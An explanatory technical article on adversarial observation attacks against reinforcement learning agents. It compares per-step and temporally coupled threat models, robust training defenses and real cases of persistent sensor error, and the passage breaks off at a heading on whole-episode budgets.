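# Observation attacks on reinforcement learning agents when perturbations persist or correlate over time

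## What is an observation attack, and what does the usual threat model assume?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the *agent*, by trial and error. The agent receives an observation of its surroundings, chooses an action, and collects a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. An observation attack falsifies the observation without changing the agent or its surroundings. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from a GPS reading. An error in the reading does not move the car, but it makes the car plan from the wrong place, so the car can drive into a wall. The error may come from someone who wants the agent to fail or from an ordinary faulty sensor. Researchers model both as an *attacker*, because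 a guarantee must hold even for the worst error the sensor could make.

A threat model specifies what the attacker may do. Most work on observation attacks uses the *per-step model*, in which the attacker may shift the observation by a small amount at every time step, and its earlier shifts do not affect which shifts it may make now. Real errors often persist or correlate over time (a badly calibrated gauge is wrong in the same direction all day), so it is unclear whether the per-step model prepares an agent for them.

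### Agents, returns and values

The example here is Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot simulated in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The agent receives eleven numbers (listed in Chen, Liu and Katz, 2026, *Beyond L_∞-Norm Sets*): the height and angle of the torso, the angles of the thigh, leg and foot joints, the horizontal and vertical speed, and the angular velocities of the torso and the three joints. It outputs a torque for each joint. The reward at each step grows with forward speed, includes a bonus for staying upright and subtracts a small penalty for effort. A fall ends the episode.

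A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes such a problem formally. It consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a reward function *R*, transition probabilities *p* and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For Hopper, a state *s* is one setting of the eleven numbers, and *p*(*s′*|*s*,*a*) is the probability that torque *a* takes the robot from *s* to *s′*. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot reached that state.

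A policy π gives the probability π(*a*|*s*) of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with a reward *k* steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power *k*. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward a hundred steps ahead counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. The value function *V*(*s*) is the average return the policy earns starting from *s*. Published scores are usually undiscounted totals over an episode; a good Hopper agent scores about 3,500. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic Markov policy, which uses only the current state and always chooses the same action in that state, does at least as well as any other policy from every state. This guarantee no longer holds when an attacker can alter the agent's observations of the state.

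### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues added the attacker to the MDP and called the result the state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. At each step, the attacker sees the true state *s* and picks a substitute *ŝ* from a permitted set *B*(*s*). The agent receives *ŝ* and draws its action from π(·|*ŝ*). The next state and the reward depend on that action and the true state *s*.

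In most experiments *B*(*s*) is a ball in the maximum norm:

$$B(s)=\{\hat s : \|\hat s-s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\}$$

The attacker may therefore change each of Hopper's eleven observed numbers by up to ε, the per-step budget, raising some and lowering others at the same time. If the torso is at height 1.25 and ε is 0.075 in the same units, the attacker may report any height from 1.175 to 1.325. If the lower figure makes the agent push off too hard, the leg still extends from its true position.

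The attacker in an SA-MDP changes only the agent's observations, so it can affect the world only through the agent's choice of action. This separates the SA-MDP from two models it is easily confused with. In a robust MDP, the agent receives the true state but the transitions are uncertain, as when a robot's mass differs from the simulated one. In a two-player Markov game, the opponent acts on the world directly and changes the true state.

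An attacker that changes only an agent's observations can reduce its reward to zero. Zhang and colleagues built an environment with three states in which the best ordinary policy takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the other two. If the attacker reports the first state as the second, and the other two as the first, the policy chooses the wrong action in every state and earns no reward. A policy that picks actions at random ignores its observations, so the attack doesn't affect it and it still earns some reward. With the same example, they proved that a stochastic Markov policy can beat every deterministic one in an SA-MDP. They also proved that there may be no Markov policy that is best from every state, because protecting one state can mean giving up reward in another.

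*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by allowing only substitute observations that leave the optimal action unchanged. An optimal robust policy then exists and coincides with the ordinary optimal one. This assumption about the attacker need not hold for a faulty sensor.

### The worst case for a fixed agent

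If the agent's policy π no longer changes, one can ask how badly the strongest permitted attacker would make it do. Write *Ṽ*(*s*) for the agent's value from state *s* under that attacker. Zhang and colleagues showed that it satisfies

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \sum_{a}\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\tilde V(s')\bigr]$$

The minimum on the left means that the attacker picks, from all permitted reports *ŝ*, the one that leaves the agent worst off. Inside the sums, *ŝ* appears only in π(*a*|*ŝ*), the probability that the agent takes action *a* after seeing the report. The transition probability and the reward depend on the true state *s*, because the report does not change the robot's physical state. The bracket adds the reward for this step to the discounted value of the next state. That value is again *Ṽ*, so it already accounts for every later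 attack.

This last term distinguishes a strong attacker from one that only minimizes the agent's immediate reward. Suppose one false report makes Hopper stumble at once, so that it earns a reward of 2 and reaches a state with value 290. Another lets it earn 3 but leaves it leaning, in a state with value 250. With γ = 0.99, the agent's expected return is 289.1 after the first report and 250.5 after the second, so the strong attacker chooses the second even though it gives the agent a higher immediate reward.

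Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess converges to a single *Ṽ*. From the attacker's side, the fixed agent and the environment form an ordinary MDP, in which the states are the true states, the actions are the false reports, and the reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore train an attacker without access to the agent's internals. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach.

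### What "independent" means

The per-step model requires only that the perturbation δ at each step satisfy ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Over an episode of a thousand steps, the permitted sequences form a product of a thousand identical balls. Calling such perturbations independent means that the limit at each step doesn't depend on the perturbations at other steps, not that the perturbations are statistically independent. An attacker may add ε to Hopper's observed height at every step, alternate between adding and subtracting it, or plan a sequence that leads to a fall.

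A constant error is therefore allowed under the per-step model, and Chen and colleagues tested one on a small scale. They took a Hopper agent that scored 3,548 without noise and shifted one of its eleven inputs by a fixed amount for the whole episode. Shifting the height by 0.1 lowered the score by about 7 per cent, and shifting it by 0.4 lowered the score to 1,094. The same 0.4 shift lowered the score to 415 when applied to the torso's angular velocity, but did no harm when applied to the torso's angle (3,584). They conclude that a single ε for every input and every state describes danger poorly, although it remains the common choice. Their replacement gives each input a separate budget that varies with the state but takes no account of earlier perturbations, so it is still a per-step model.

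The Bellman equation above depends on the product structure. It takes the minimum separately in each state, which is valid because the attacker's choice of report now does not restrict its choices at the next step. This separation fails when perturbations are temporally coupled, meaning that each must also stay close to the one before it, because the attacker's options then depend on the previous perturbation as well as the true state.

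Zhang and colleagues (2020) also assumed that the attacker is stationary, deterministic and Markov, so it always replaces a given true state with the same false one. They justified this by the attacks then in use, which relied on the current input and a frozen network, and they left attackers that remember or change over time to future work. Against a fixed Markov agent, the assumption does not weaken the attacker, which faces an ordinary MDP where some policy of this kind is optimal. The analysis is less simple when the agent has memory. *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) allows history-dependent agents but keeps the same set *B*(*s*) at every step.

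### The benchmark tasks

Most of the evidence comes from four MuJoCo robots. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, HalfCheetah is a flat two-legged runner and Ant has four legs. The table lists the standard budgets and the scores that *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) reports for undefended agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The last column gives the lowest average score among the attacks tested.

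| Task | Numbers observed | ε | No attack | Random noise | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | −2,580 |

Random noise of the permitted size lowers Ant's score by about 7 per cent, while a planned attack of the same size lowers it below zero. A negative score typically means that the attacker has made the robot run backwards.

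### Defenses built on the per-step model

The first defense with a theory behind it came with the SA-MDP itself. Zhang and colleagues proved that an attacker can reduce the agent's value by at most a constant times the largest total variation distance between the agent's action probabilities at a true state and at a permitted false one. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to the same event. The result suggests adding a training penalty, now usually called the SA regularizer, that pushes the agent to act alike on neighbouring inputs. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrected an error in the constant, which at γ = 0.99 raises it from 19,802 to 20,000 times the largest possible reward. Both versions of the bound are very loose. The loss can never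 exceed 200 times the largest reward, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below 0.01, and it is useful mainly as a reason for the penalty.

ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) followed in 2021. Zhang and colleagues train an attacker network to reduce a fixed agent's reward, then train the agent against the fixed attacker, and repeat. Their strongest version added the SA regularizer and a recurrent network, which carries a memory of past observations. Across hundreds of attackers, its worst score was 1,772 on Hopper and 4,806 on HalfCheetah, compared with 1,076 and 3,028 for the regularizer alone.

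The attacker in ATLA has to search the whole observation space, which for Ant means choosing 111 numbers at every step. PA-AD, an attack that Sun and colleagues published the same year, splits the task between a learned "director", which chooses the direction in which to push the agent's action, and an optimization routine, the "actor", which finds the perturbation within the ε-ball that pushes it that way. In theory, the best director still yields an optimal attack, but the attacker must know the agent's network. On Ant, ATLA's best agent scored 3,765 under the older learned attack and 220 under PA-AD.

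PA-ATLA trains an agent in alternation with a PA-AD attacker. Its Ant agent earned a reward of 2,986 under PA-AD. PA-ATLA did not always improve on ATLA, however. On Hopper, the older learned attack reduced PA-ATLA's reward to 1,529, while ATLA earned 1,772 under the same attack.

*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduces WocaR, a method that needs no trained attacker. WocaR computes which actions an attacker could trick the agent into at the next state, and learns a pessimistic value function by assuming the worst of them. The exact set of these actions is hard to compute, so WocaR bounds the network's outputs to get a slightly larger set. The resulting estimate is a lower bound on the true worst-case value. The agent trains to raise this bound, with a smoothness penalty weighted more heavily in critical states. WocaR needed half as many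 training steps as the ATLA methods on three of the robots and three quarters as many on Ant.

### Which per-step defenses lead in 2025 and 2026

Later defenses have outperformed WocaR. Li and colleagues argue that training against the strongest attacker creates many poor solutions where gradient methods get stuck. Their defense, BAR-PPO, trains against an attacker that maximizes the change in the agent's action probabilities, regardless of the effect on reward. Andam and colleagues instead maximize ordinary return under an explicit limit on how much harm an attack may do, and increase the weight on robustness whenever the agent exceeds that limit. They call this family of methods RaC, for "robustness as a constraint". The table gives the lowest average score across the attacks each group ran.

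| Task | WocaR, in Li and colleagues | BAR-PPO | WocaR value term alone, in Andam and colleagues | The same with SA regularizer | Best RaC method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,171 | 1,340 | 596 | 1,151 | 1,487 |
| Walker2d | 1,064 | 2,699 | 185 | 4,444 | 4,644 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,270 | 3,181 | −89 | 4,397 | 4,802 |
| Ant | 1,830 | 2,825 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The left and right halves are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues trained 17 agents per method and reported the median one, whereas Andam and colleagues searched over training settings and reported the agent that held up best. The collapse in the fourth column is for WocaR without its smoothness penalty, which Liang and colleagues included in the published method and Andam and colleagues removed. The collapse does contradict the original claim that WocaR still does well on Hopper without the penalty,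 which Liang and colleagues tested against far fewer attackers. Most of the protection seems to come from smoothness, and the pessimistic value function adds to it.

Other results also suggest that no single method is best. On Hopper, CAR-PPO, from *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), scored at least 1,990 under each of six types of attack, while BAR-PPO's lowest score under the same six was 1,340. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that moving WocaR from PPO to SAC, an algorithm that reuses old experience, did not work consistently across four tasks. Liu and colleagues took a different approach, keeping several trained policies and switching among them according to the rewards received. In their tests, the Walker2d agent scored 5,803 under PA-AD, compared with 2,722 for WocaR.

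Evaluations have become far more thorough. Andam and colleagues attacked each agent with 2,328 separately configured attackers, where earlier work had used between 30 and 216. This took about 33,000 processor-hours for three robots. Every attacker could still choose any perturbation within a ball of radius ε at each step, regardless of its perturbation at the previous step.

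## Does it matter whether an error persists or flips from step to step?

Two sequences of errors can have the same per-step budget and still do very different amounts of damage. A point on a line is enough to show this. A controller tries to hold the point at zero. At each step it reads the position *x*(*t*) plus an error *p*(*t*), and moves the point back by *k* times that reading:

$$x(t+1)=x(t)-k\,[x(t)+p(t)],\qquad |p(t)|\le\varepsilon$$

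As in an SA-MDP, the error changes only the reading, so it affects the point only through the controller's response. With *k* = 0.5 and no error, the point's distance to zero halves at every step.

### Three patterns with the same budget

Let ε = 1 cm, with the point starting at zero. In the first case, the sensor always reads 1 cm too high. The controller moves the point to −0.5, then −0.75, then −0.875, and on towards −1, where the reading is zero and the corrections stop. The point settles at a distance ε from its target, so the mean squared error is ε². Raising *k* towards 1 makes the point settle sooner but doesn't reduce this error.

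When the error alternates between +1 and −1, the point moves to −0.5, 0.25, −0.375, 0.3125, and settles into alternating between two positions, *c* and −*c*. Substituting *x*(*t*) = *c*(−1)ᵗ and *p*(*t*) = ε(−1)ᵗ into the equation gives −*c* = (1 − *k*)*c* − *k*ε, so *c* = *k*ε/(2 − *k*). For *k* = 0.5, the point alternates between ε/3 and −ε/3, and the mean squared error is ε²/9.

If a coin toss decides the sign at each step, the result lies between those for a persistent error and one that flips every step. Each new error is independent of the current position, so the long-run mean square *m* satisfies *m* = (1 − *k*)²*m* + *k*²ε². This gives *m* = *k*ε²/(2 − *k*), or ε²/3 when *k* = 1/2.

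Applying the equation repeatedly explains the ranking. Once the effect of the starting position has died out,

$$x(t)=-\bigl[\tfrac12\,p(t-1)+\tfrac14\,p(t-2)+\tfrac18\,p(t-3)+\dots\bigr]$$

The weights add up to 1, so the position is a weighted average of past errors with the sign reversed. Alternating errors largely cancel in this average, while constant errors do not. An average of numbers within ε of zero is also within ε of zero, so a constant error of size ε is the worst that the per-step model allows here.

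An error can have most of this effect without lasting a whole episode. If its sign flips every *n* steps, the point strays by up to ε(1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*), where *q* = (1 − *k*)ⁿ. With *k* = 0.5, that is 0.33ε for one step, 0.6ε for two and 0.94ε for five.

### When alternation is worse

The ranking reverses if the controller overcorrects. With *k* = 1.5, it moves the point past zero at every step, and the weights in the sum become 1.5, −0.75, 0.375 and so on. A constant error still produces an offset of ε, but an alternating error changes sign in step with the weights and makes the point swing between −3ε and 3ε.

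A controller that responds to changes can ignore a constant error altogether. Suppose its task is to bring a moving point to rest, and it estimates the speed *v*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) − *x*(*t* − 1) by subtracting the previous position reading from the current one. It then brakes in proportion:

$$v(t+1)=v(t)-k\,[v(t)+p(t)-p(t-1)]$$

A constant offset cancels in the subtraction. An error that alternates in sign produces a difference of 2ε at every step, the largest possible, and moves the point back and forth at a speed of 2ε/3 per step when *k* = 0.5. An error that persists and then flips once produces the highest speed. The point is at rest when the difference of 2ε arrives, and it reaches a speed of ε in one step.

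The table gives the mean squared deviation from the target, which is zero position for the position controllers and zero speed for the braking controller.

| Error pattern | Position controller, *k* = 0.5 | Position controller, *k* = 1.5 | Braking controller, *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | ε² | ε² | 0 |
| Random signs | ε²/3 | 3ε² | ε²/3 |
| Alternating | ε²/9 | 9ε² | 4ε²/9 |

The worst pattern therefore depends on both the controller and the system it controls, which engineers call the *plant*. A trained agent can combine both kinds of response. Hopper's policy receives both angles and speeds, and Chen and colleagues found that the same constant shift did no harm on one input but ruined performance on another.

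According to *Optimality of Affine Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026), it is an open question how far protection against independent errors carries over to correlated ones in linear systems with random disturbances. In the paper's numerical experiments, a controller designed for correlated disturbances had lower costs than standard designs when the disturbances were correlated, and was only mildly overcautious when they were not.

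### What constant offsets do to trained robots

Robot builders often add fresh zero-mean noise to the observations at each training step. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (Shehata, 2026) describes how this was not enough for a humanoid robot that had learned a Japanese festival dance. The robot estimates its own position, and such estimates drift and have persistent offsets. An agent trained only with zero-mean noise still relies on the estimate, so it moves sideways in response to the false position and falls.

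Shehata then trained a version with drifting errors. It earned a lower simulated reward than the previous version (35.4 against 40.3) because it had learned to rely less on the position estimate and strayed 0.52 to 0.62 m from the reference path. On the real floor, it was the first version to sustain the dance without a safety rope. This evidence comes from one robot and one dance. Shehata also began deploying repaired controller files with this version, which removed another cause of falls, so the new noise model may not account for all of the improvement.

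Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of error more cleanly in a simulated test. In *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, they trained a robot hand with 22 joints to fit two objects together, such as a plunger and a syringe. During training, the estimated positions of the objects carried random noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm on each axis. Performance stayed above 60 per cent when they tripled the noise. They then added a constant shift to the estimates for the whole episode, as a misaligned camera would. With the larger shifts, the agent did worse on the syringe task than one that used no vision. The agent's memory can help it average out noise that changes at every step, but averaging does not remove a constant shift.

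Both results concern agents trained on random noise. An agent trained against a strong per-step attacker may still encounter constant errors, since the per-step model allows them. A later section reports measurements of how such agents perform against errors structured in time.

### Persistent errors outside the laboratory

*Calibration and instrument bias.* On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. They collided at about 278 feet, although the helicopter's route had a ceiling of 200 feet. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the US National Transportation Safety Board, reports that the board found the crew's altimeter had probably read about 100 feet too low. Three other helicopters from the same battalion showed the same discrepancy.

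An altimeter's permitted tolerances can add up to more than 100 feet, even if no single part is faulty. According to *Fatal Discrepancy* (Brotak, 2026), the altimeters tested on those three helicopters were off by 29 to 45 feet with the engine off, and read 80 to 100 feet too low once the rotor was turning. Crews check the altimeter before take-off with the rotor still, so the check could not reveal the larger error. The altimeter was one of many factors in the accident, but its error affected altitude in the same way as the constant error in the example above, so a crew could hold the indicated height perfectly and still fly too high.

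Medical sensors can be biased in the same way. The US FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* describes sensors that showed lower glucose than the patient really had. It warns that such readings "over an extended period" may lead people with diabetes to skip insulin or eat too much carbohydrate. By January 7, 2026, the manufacturer, Abbott, had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem.

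Some errors, called drift, start small and grow. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) uses logs from spacecraft gyroscopes, which measure rotation, and finds a drift of about 30° in all of them. To simulate further wear or temperature changes, it adds a bias *b*(*t*) = *b*₀ + *rt*, a fixed offset plus an error that grows at a constant rate. The per-step model fits drift poorly because drift changes very little from one step to the next, but ε must cover its final size, and an ε that large also permits large jumps at every step.

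*Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) simulates a sensor that gradually loses calibration from step 300 onwards. A controller that plans with the original sensor model develops a persistent tracking error. A robust version stays within its constraints but cannot correct the bias. Only a controller that updates its sensor model recovers its tracking.

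Late readings also produce correlated errors. If a car moving at a steady speed receives its position a few steps late, the reading is behind the car by the same distance every time. *STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026) attacks simulated self-driving cars by replacing the current camera image or vehicle data with an older one. Each old reading is genuine, so it looks plausible on its own.

Someone who broadcasts counterfeit satellite signals can give every ship in an area a false position. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026), a Georgia Institute of Technology study, used tracking data from more than 367,000 vessels to make the first global measurement of such spoofing at sea. According to *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026), a summary by RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, the study found 31 areas with persistently abnormal GPS data, at least 22 of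 which showed strong evidence of large-scale spoofing.

The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in May 2025 in the Red Sea, one of the affected regions. gCaptain, a shipping news site, reported that vessels there had several hours of GPS interference the day before. Independent analysts attribute the grounding to spoofing, though Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that the ship's owner has not confirmed that cause.

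### Are sudden reversals realistic?

These cases support an objection to the per-step model that Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) raise in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*. In their example, the per-step model lets an attacker blow wind hard towards the southeast at one step and towards the northwest at the next. Real wind will probably keep blowing in a similar direction a moment later. An agent that prepares for such reversals may become too cautious, giving up reward to guard against something that never happens.

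Weather records fit this description over short periods. Around the time of the Washington collision, the wind was 14 knots with gusts to 23, and its direction varied only between 270° and 330°, according to Homendy. But wind pushes an aircraft without affecting its instruments, so it is only loosely comparable to false observations. The altimeter and the glucose sensors are better evidence that observation errors persist.

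Liang and colleagues also offer the intuition that an agent finds it harder to keep its balance when an attacker always pushes the same way than when the pushes alternate between left and right. The position controller with *k* = 0.5 fits this intuition, but the overcorrecting controller and the braking controller do the opposite, so it cannot be a general rule.

The main reply is that a per-step bound requires no assumption about where the error comes from. The per-step model allows any sequence of errors that stays within ε, including slowly changing ones, so a guarantee against every per-step attack covers a constant bias, a slow drift and abrupt flips from step to step. A guarantee that assumes slow change no longer holds if the error changes faster than assumed.

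Errors sometimes persist and then jump. In May 2022, the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar was passing through the Great Barrier Reef when one of its GPS units began to give a false position, probably because of a faulty antenna. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Near grounding of Rosco Poplar, off Bond Reef, Hydrographers Passage, Queensland* (2024) reports that the unit indicated acceptable accuracy, so no alarm sounded. The second mate checked the position against a navigation light, but took the range and bearing from the same electronic chart, which relied on the faulty unit. The ship passed less than 200 m from a reef that ships normally clear by about 1,500 m. Then the displayed position moved 1,704 m almost instantly. The error had lasted long enough to mislead the crew, and a limit on the rate of change would have excluded the jump at the end.

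Spoofed positions also jump. Windward, a maritime data company, reported jumps averaging 6,300 km in the first quarter of 2025, according to gCaptain. An attacker who can write directly to the agent's input has even more freedom, since reversing the sign of a number takes no effort. Some attackers may still prefer gradual change. *TCRL* (2026) gives the example of a laser that is aimed at a car's camera and brightens slowly, imitating low morning sun to avoid an immediate alarm.

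The wider guarantee reduces performance, as the braking controller shows. If the error can take any value within ε at each step, the difference between consecutive readings can be wrong by 2ε, and a cautious designer will make the controller respond weakly to that difference. If the error can change by at most ε/5 per step, the limit Liang and colleagues use in most of their tests, the difference can be wrong by only a tenth as much, and the controller can safely brake harder. Whether the extra performance justifies the narrower guarantee depends on how confident the designer is about the source of the error.

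A designer who doesn't know which kind of error to expect can test for both. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) computes how far observations can deviate before the value of a finished policy, for an agent with imperfect observations, falls below a chosen threshold. It does this once for "sticky" deviations, which stay the same at every step, as with a damaged temperature sensor, and once for deviations that may exploit the policy's dependence on its history.

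## How can dependence across time be written into a threat model?

Most real errors fall between a constant deviation and one that can change completely at every step. To train or test an agent against them, a designer needs a rule for which sequences of perturbations the attacker may produce. Published rules exclude very different sequences. Some limit how quickly the perturbation changes, and others limit how often or how much the attacker may interfere over a whole episode. In a delay attack, the attacker replaces current readings with old ones.

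### A limit on the change from one step to the next

Liang and colleagues keep the per-step budget and add a second condition. If *p*(*t*) is the reported state minus the true one, the attacker must satisfy

$$\|p(t)\|\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|p(t+1)-p(t)\|\le\bar\varepsilon$$

The per-step budget ε still limits the size of the perturbation, while the coupling bound ε̄ limits how much it can change from one step to the next. For Hopper, where ε = 0.075, the usual ε̄ of ε/5 is 0.015, so an attacker that overstates the torso's height by 0.05 at one step must overstate it by between 0.035 and 0.065 at the next. In the maximum norm, the bound applies separately to each of the observation's eleven numbers, so the reported height may drift up while the reported speed drifts down. At the next step, the attacker can perturb each number within at most a fifth of the range the per-step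 model allows, which over eleven numbers is less than one part in 48 million of the volume.

A full reversal from +ε to −ε is a change of 2ε, so it takes ten steps. In some of the tasks with fewer observed variables, Liang and colleagues use ε/10 instead, so a reversal takes twenty steps. They report that their trained agents' final performance differs by no more than 5 per cent between the two settings.

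Whether ten steps is slow depends on how often the agent acts. The simulated Hopper acts every 0.008 seconds, so its error can swing from one extreme to the other in 0.08 seconds. HalfCheetah acts every 0.05 seconds, so the same swing takes half a second. The rule with ε̄ = ε/5 excludes flicker, but it still allows errors that change far faster than those of a miscalibrated altimeter or a drifting gyroscope. Modeling slow drift requires a much smaller ε̄, and an even smaller one if the agent acts more often.

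The definition does not restrict the first perturbation, so an attacker may begin the episode at the full ε and stay there, however small ε̄ is. At ε̄ = 0, the perturbation must be constant. Constant perturbations were used before the term "temporally coupled" existed, because an attack that takes longer to compute than the gap between two observations is useless against an agent that acts in real time. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) therefore computes a single "universal" perturbation in advance and applies it regardless of the state.

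Some attacks are called "temporal" or aim to look smooth over time but still use the ordinary per-step threat model. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the size of each perturbation but does not constrain how successive perturbations relate. *CIVA* (2026), an attack on agents that predict ahead with a learned model of their surroundings, treats smoothness over time as a mark of a stealthy attack, but its formal constraint only limits the perturbation of each video frame to ε.

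### Why a coupled attacker cannot do more damage than a per-step one

A temporally coupled perturbation must meet the per-step model's only condition and a second one, so every coupled sequence is also allowed under the per-step model. Raising ε̄ loosens one of the conditions, so it can only add sequences.

Above a certain value of ε̄ the coupling condition excludes nothing. The triangle inequality gives

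$$\|p(t+1)-p(t)\|\le\|p(t+1)\|+\|p(t)\|\le 2\varepsilon$$

so two perturbations of size at most ε can never differ by more than 2ε. If ε̄ is 2ε or larger, the two models coincide. No smaller value will do, because the per-step model lets the attacker jump from +ε to −ε, and a bound below 2ε excludes that jump.

The same argument holds for an attacker that reacts to events, which follows a strategy rather than a fixed sequence. Any strategy that always respects both limits also respects the first, so a per-step attacker with the same information could follow it too. The best per-step strategy therefore leaves the agent with a return no higher than the best coupled strategy does. The two attackers need the same information because a coupled attacker has to remember its last perturbation, and a per-step attacker that sees only the current state cannot always copy its strategy. The next section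 covers when this matters.

For the controllers from the previous section, the worst case grows with ε̄. The table gives the furthest an optimal attacker can drive each one from its target once start-up effects have died out.

| Coupling bound ε̄ | Position controller, *k* = 0.5 | Position controller, *k* = 1.5 | Braking controller, *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ε | ε | 0 |
| 0.2ε | ε | 1.2ε | 0.2ε |
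| ε | ε | 2ε | 0.75ε |
| 2ε or more | ε | 3ε | ε |

For the position controller with *k* = 0.5, a constant error is the worst case, so coupling does not weaken the attack. The worst error for the overcorrecting controller alternates between ε and ε − ε̄, which drives the point to a distance of ε + ε̄. Against the braking controller, the attacker holds the error at −ε and then raises it to +ε as fast as ε̄ allows. A looser bound does not help the agent in any column.

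In experiments, however, loosening the bound can weaken an attack. Liang and colleagues' coupled attack on a WocaR agent worked well at ε̄ = 0.02 but became weaker at looser bounds. This could not happen with an exactly optimal attacker, but theirs was a trained network. A later section explains why such attackers can do better with fewer options.

### Comparing with the last ten perturbations

A bound on the most recent change in the perturbation does not depend on earlier changes, so an attacker can reverse the perturbation every ten steps for a whole episode without violating the bound. Liang and colleagues therefore also tested an attacker with a short memory, applying the coupling constraint to the mean of the perturbations from the past ten steps.

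They describe this rule in words, which leave two readings open. On one reading, the mean itself may move by at most ε̄ per step. But when the ten-step window moves forward, one perturbation enters and one leaves, so the mean changes by only a tenth of the difference between them. The condition would then be ‖*p*(*t*) − *p*(*t* − 10)‖ ≤ 10ε̄. With ε̄ = ε/5 the right-hand side is 2ε, and the condition excludes nothing. The more plausible reading is that each new perturbation must lie close to the mean of the previous ten:

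$$\Bigl\|\,p(t)-\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}p(t-i)\Bigr\|\le\bar\varepsilon$$

This rule slows large swings considerably. Suppose the error has been +ε for ten steps and the attacker wants to reverse it. With ε̄ = ε/5, the attacker can lower the error to 0.8ε at once, but further changes are slower because the old values leave the averaging window one at a time. In the long run the error can fall by only about 0.036ε per step, so the reversal takes roughly fifty steps instead of ten.

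However, small, quick changes become easier. If the mean is zero, the attacker may alternate between +ε/5 and −ε/5 at every step, a change of 2ε/5, which is twice what the original rule allows. Neither rule is a stricter version of the other. Both stay within the per-step model because the limit ε on size still applies.

Liang and colleagues' game-theoretic defense, GRAD, which a later section explains, scored highest against this attacker on all five robots they tested. Its lead over the next-best defense ranged from 5 per cent on HalfCheetah to 36 per cent on Humanoid, a simulated human figure.

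### A bound that grows during the attack

*TCRL* starts from attacks that escalate. In one of its examples, an attacker hijacks the indoor positioning signal in a warehouse and shifts a robot's reported position a little further along one axis at each step, until the robot drives into an area with hazardous materials. To let the attack intensify, *TCRL* makes the coupling bound depend on the size of the previous perturbation:

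$$\bar\varepsilon(t)=\bar\varepsilon(t-1)+\alpha\,\|p(t-1)\|,\qquad \|p(t)-p(t-1)\|\le\bar\varepsilon(t)$$

The factor α lies between 0 and 1. The long version of *TCRL* includes this definition, but the three-page abstract in the AAMAS 2026 proceedings omits it.

A norm is never negative, so the bound never shrinks, and sooner or later a persistent attack lifts it past the point where it matters. Suppose it starts at 0.2ε, α is 0.1 and the attacker always uses perturbations of the full size ε. The bound then rises by 0.1ε per step:

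$$\bar\varepsilon(n)=0.2\,\varepsilon+0.1\,\varepsilon\,n$$

After 18 steps the limit reaches 2ε, and the attacker then has all the freedom of the per-step model. Halving the size of the perturbations delays this to step 36, and using full-size perturbations with α = 0.01 delays it to step 180. Even then, the rule would restrict the attacker for less than a fifth of a thousand-step episode.

As a side effect, the rule lets an attacker that holds a constant error of ε drop it to zero in a single step after eight steps, or reverse it in a single step after 18. This resembles the *Rosco Poplar*'s GPS error, which persisted and then jumped. The examples in *TCRL* describe gradual escalation, but the formula limits only how fast the error changes, so an attacker can start at full strength.

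The attack algorithm in the appendix of *TCRL* differs from the definition. At each step it searches for a harmful false state and projects the result onto a ball of radius ε̄(*t*) around the true state. This limits the size of the perturbation without comparing it with the previous one, so the error can flip sign at every step as long as it starts small. The radius can grow by at most a factor of 1 + α per step. Starting from 0.2ε with α = 0.1, it reaches ε after 17 steps. The result is a per-step attack with a warm-up period, which is closer to the examples of escalation but no longer couples one perturbation to the next.

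### Budgets for a whole episode

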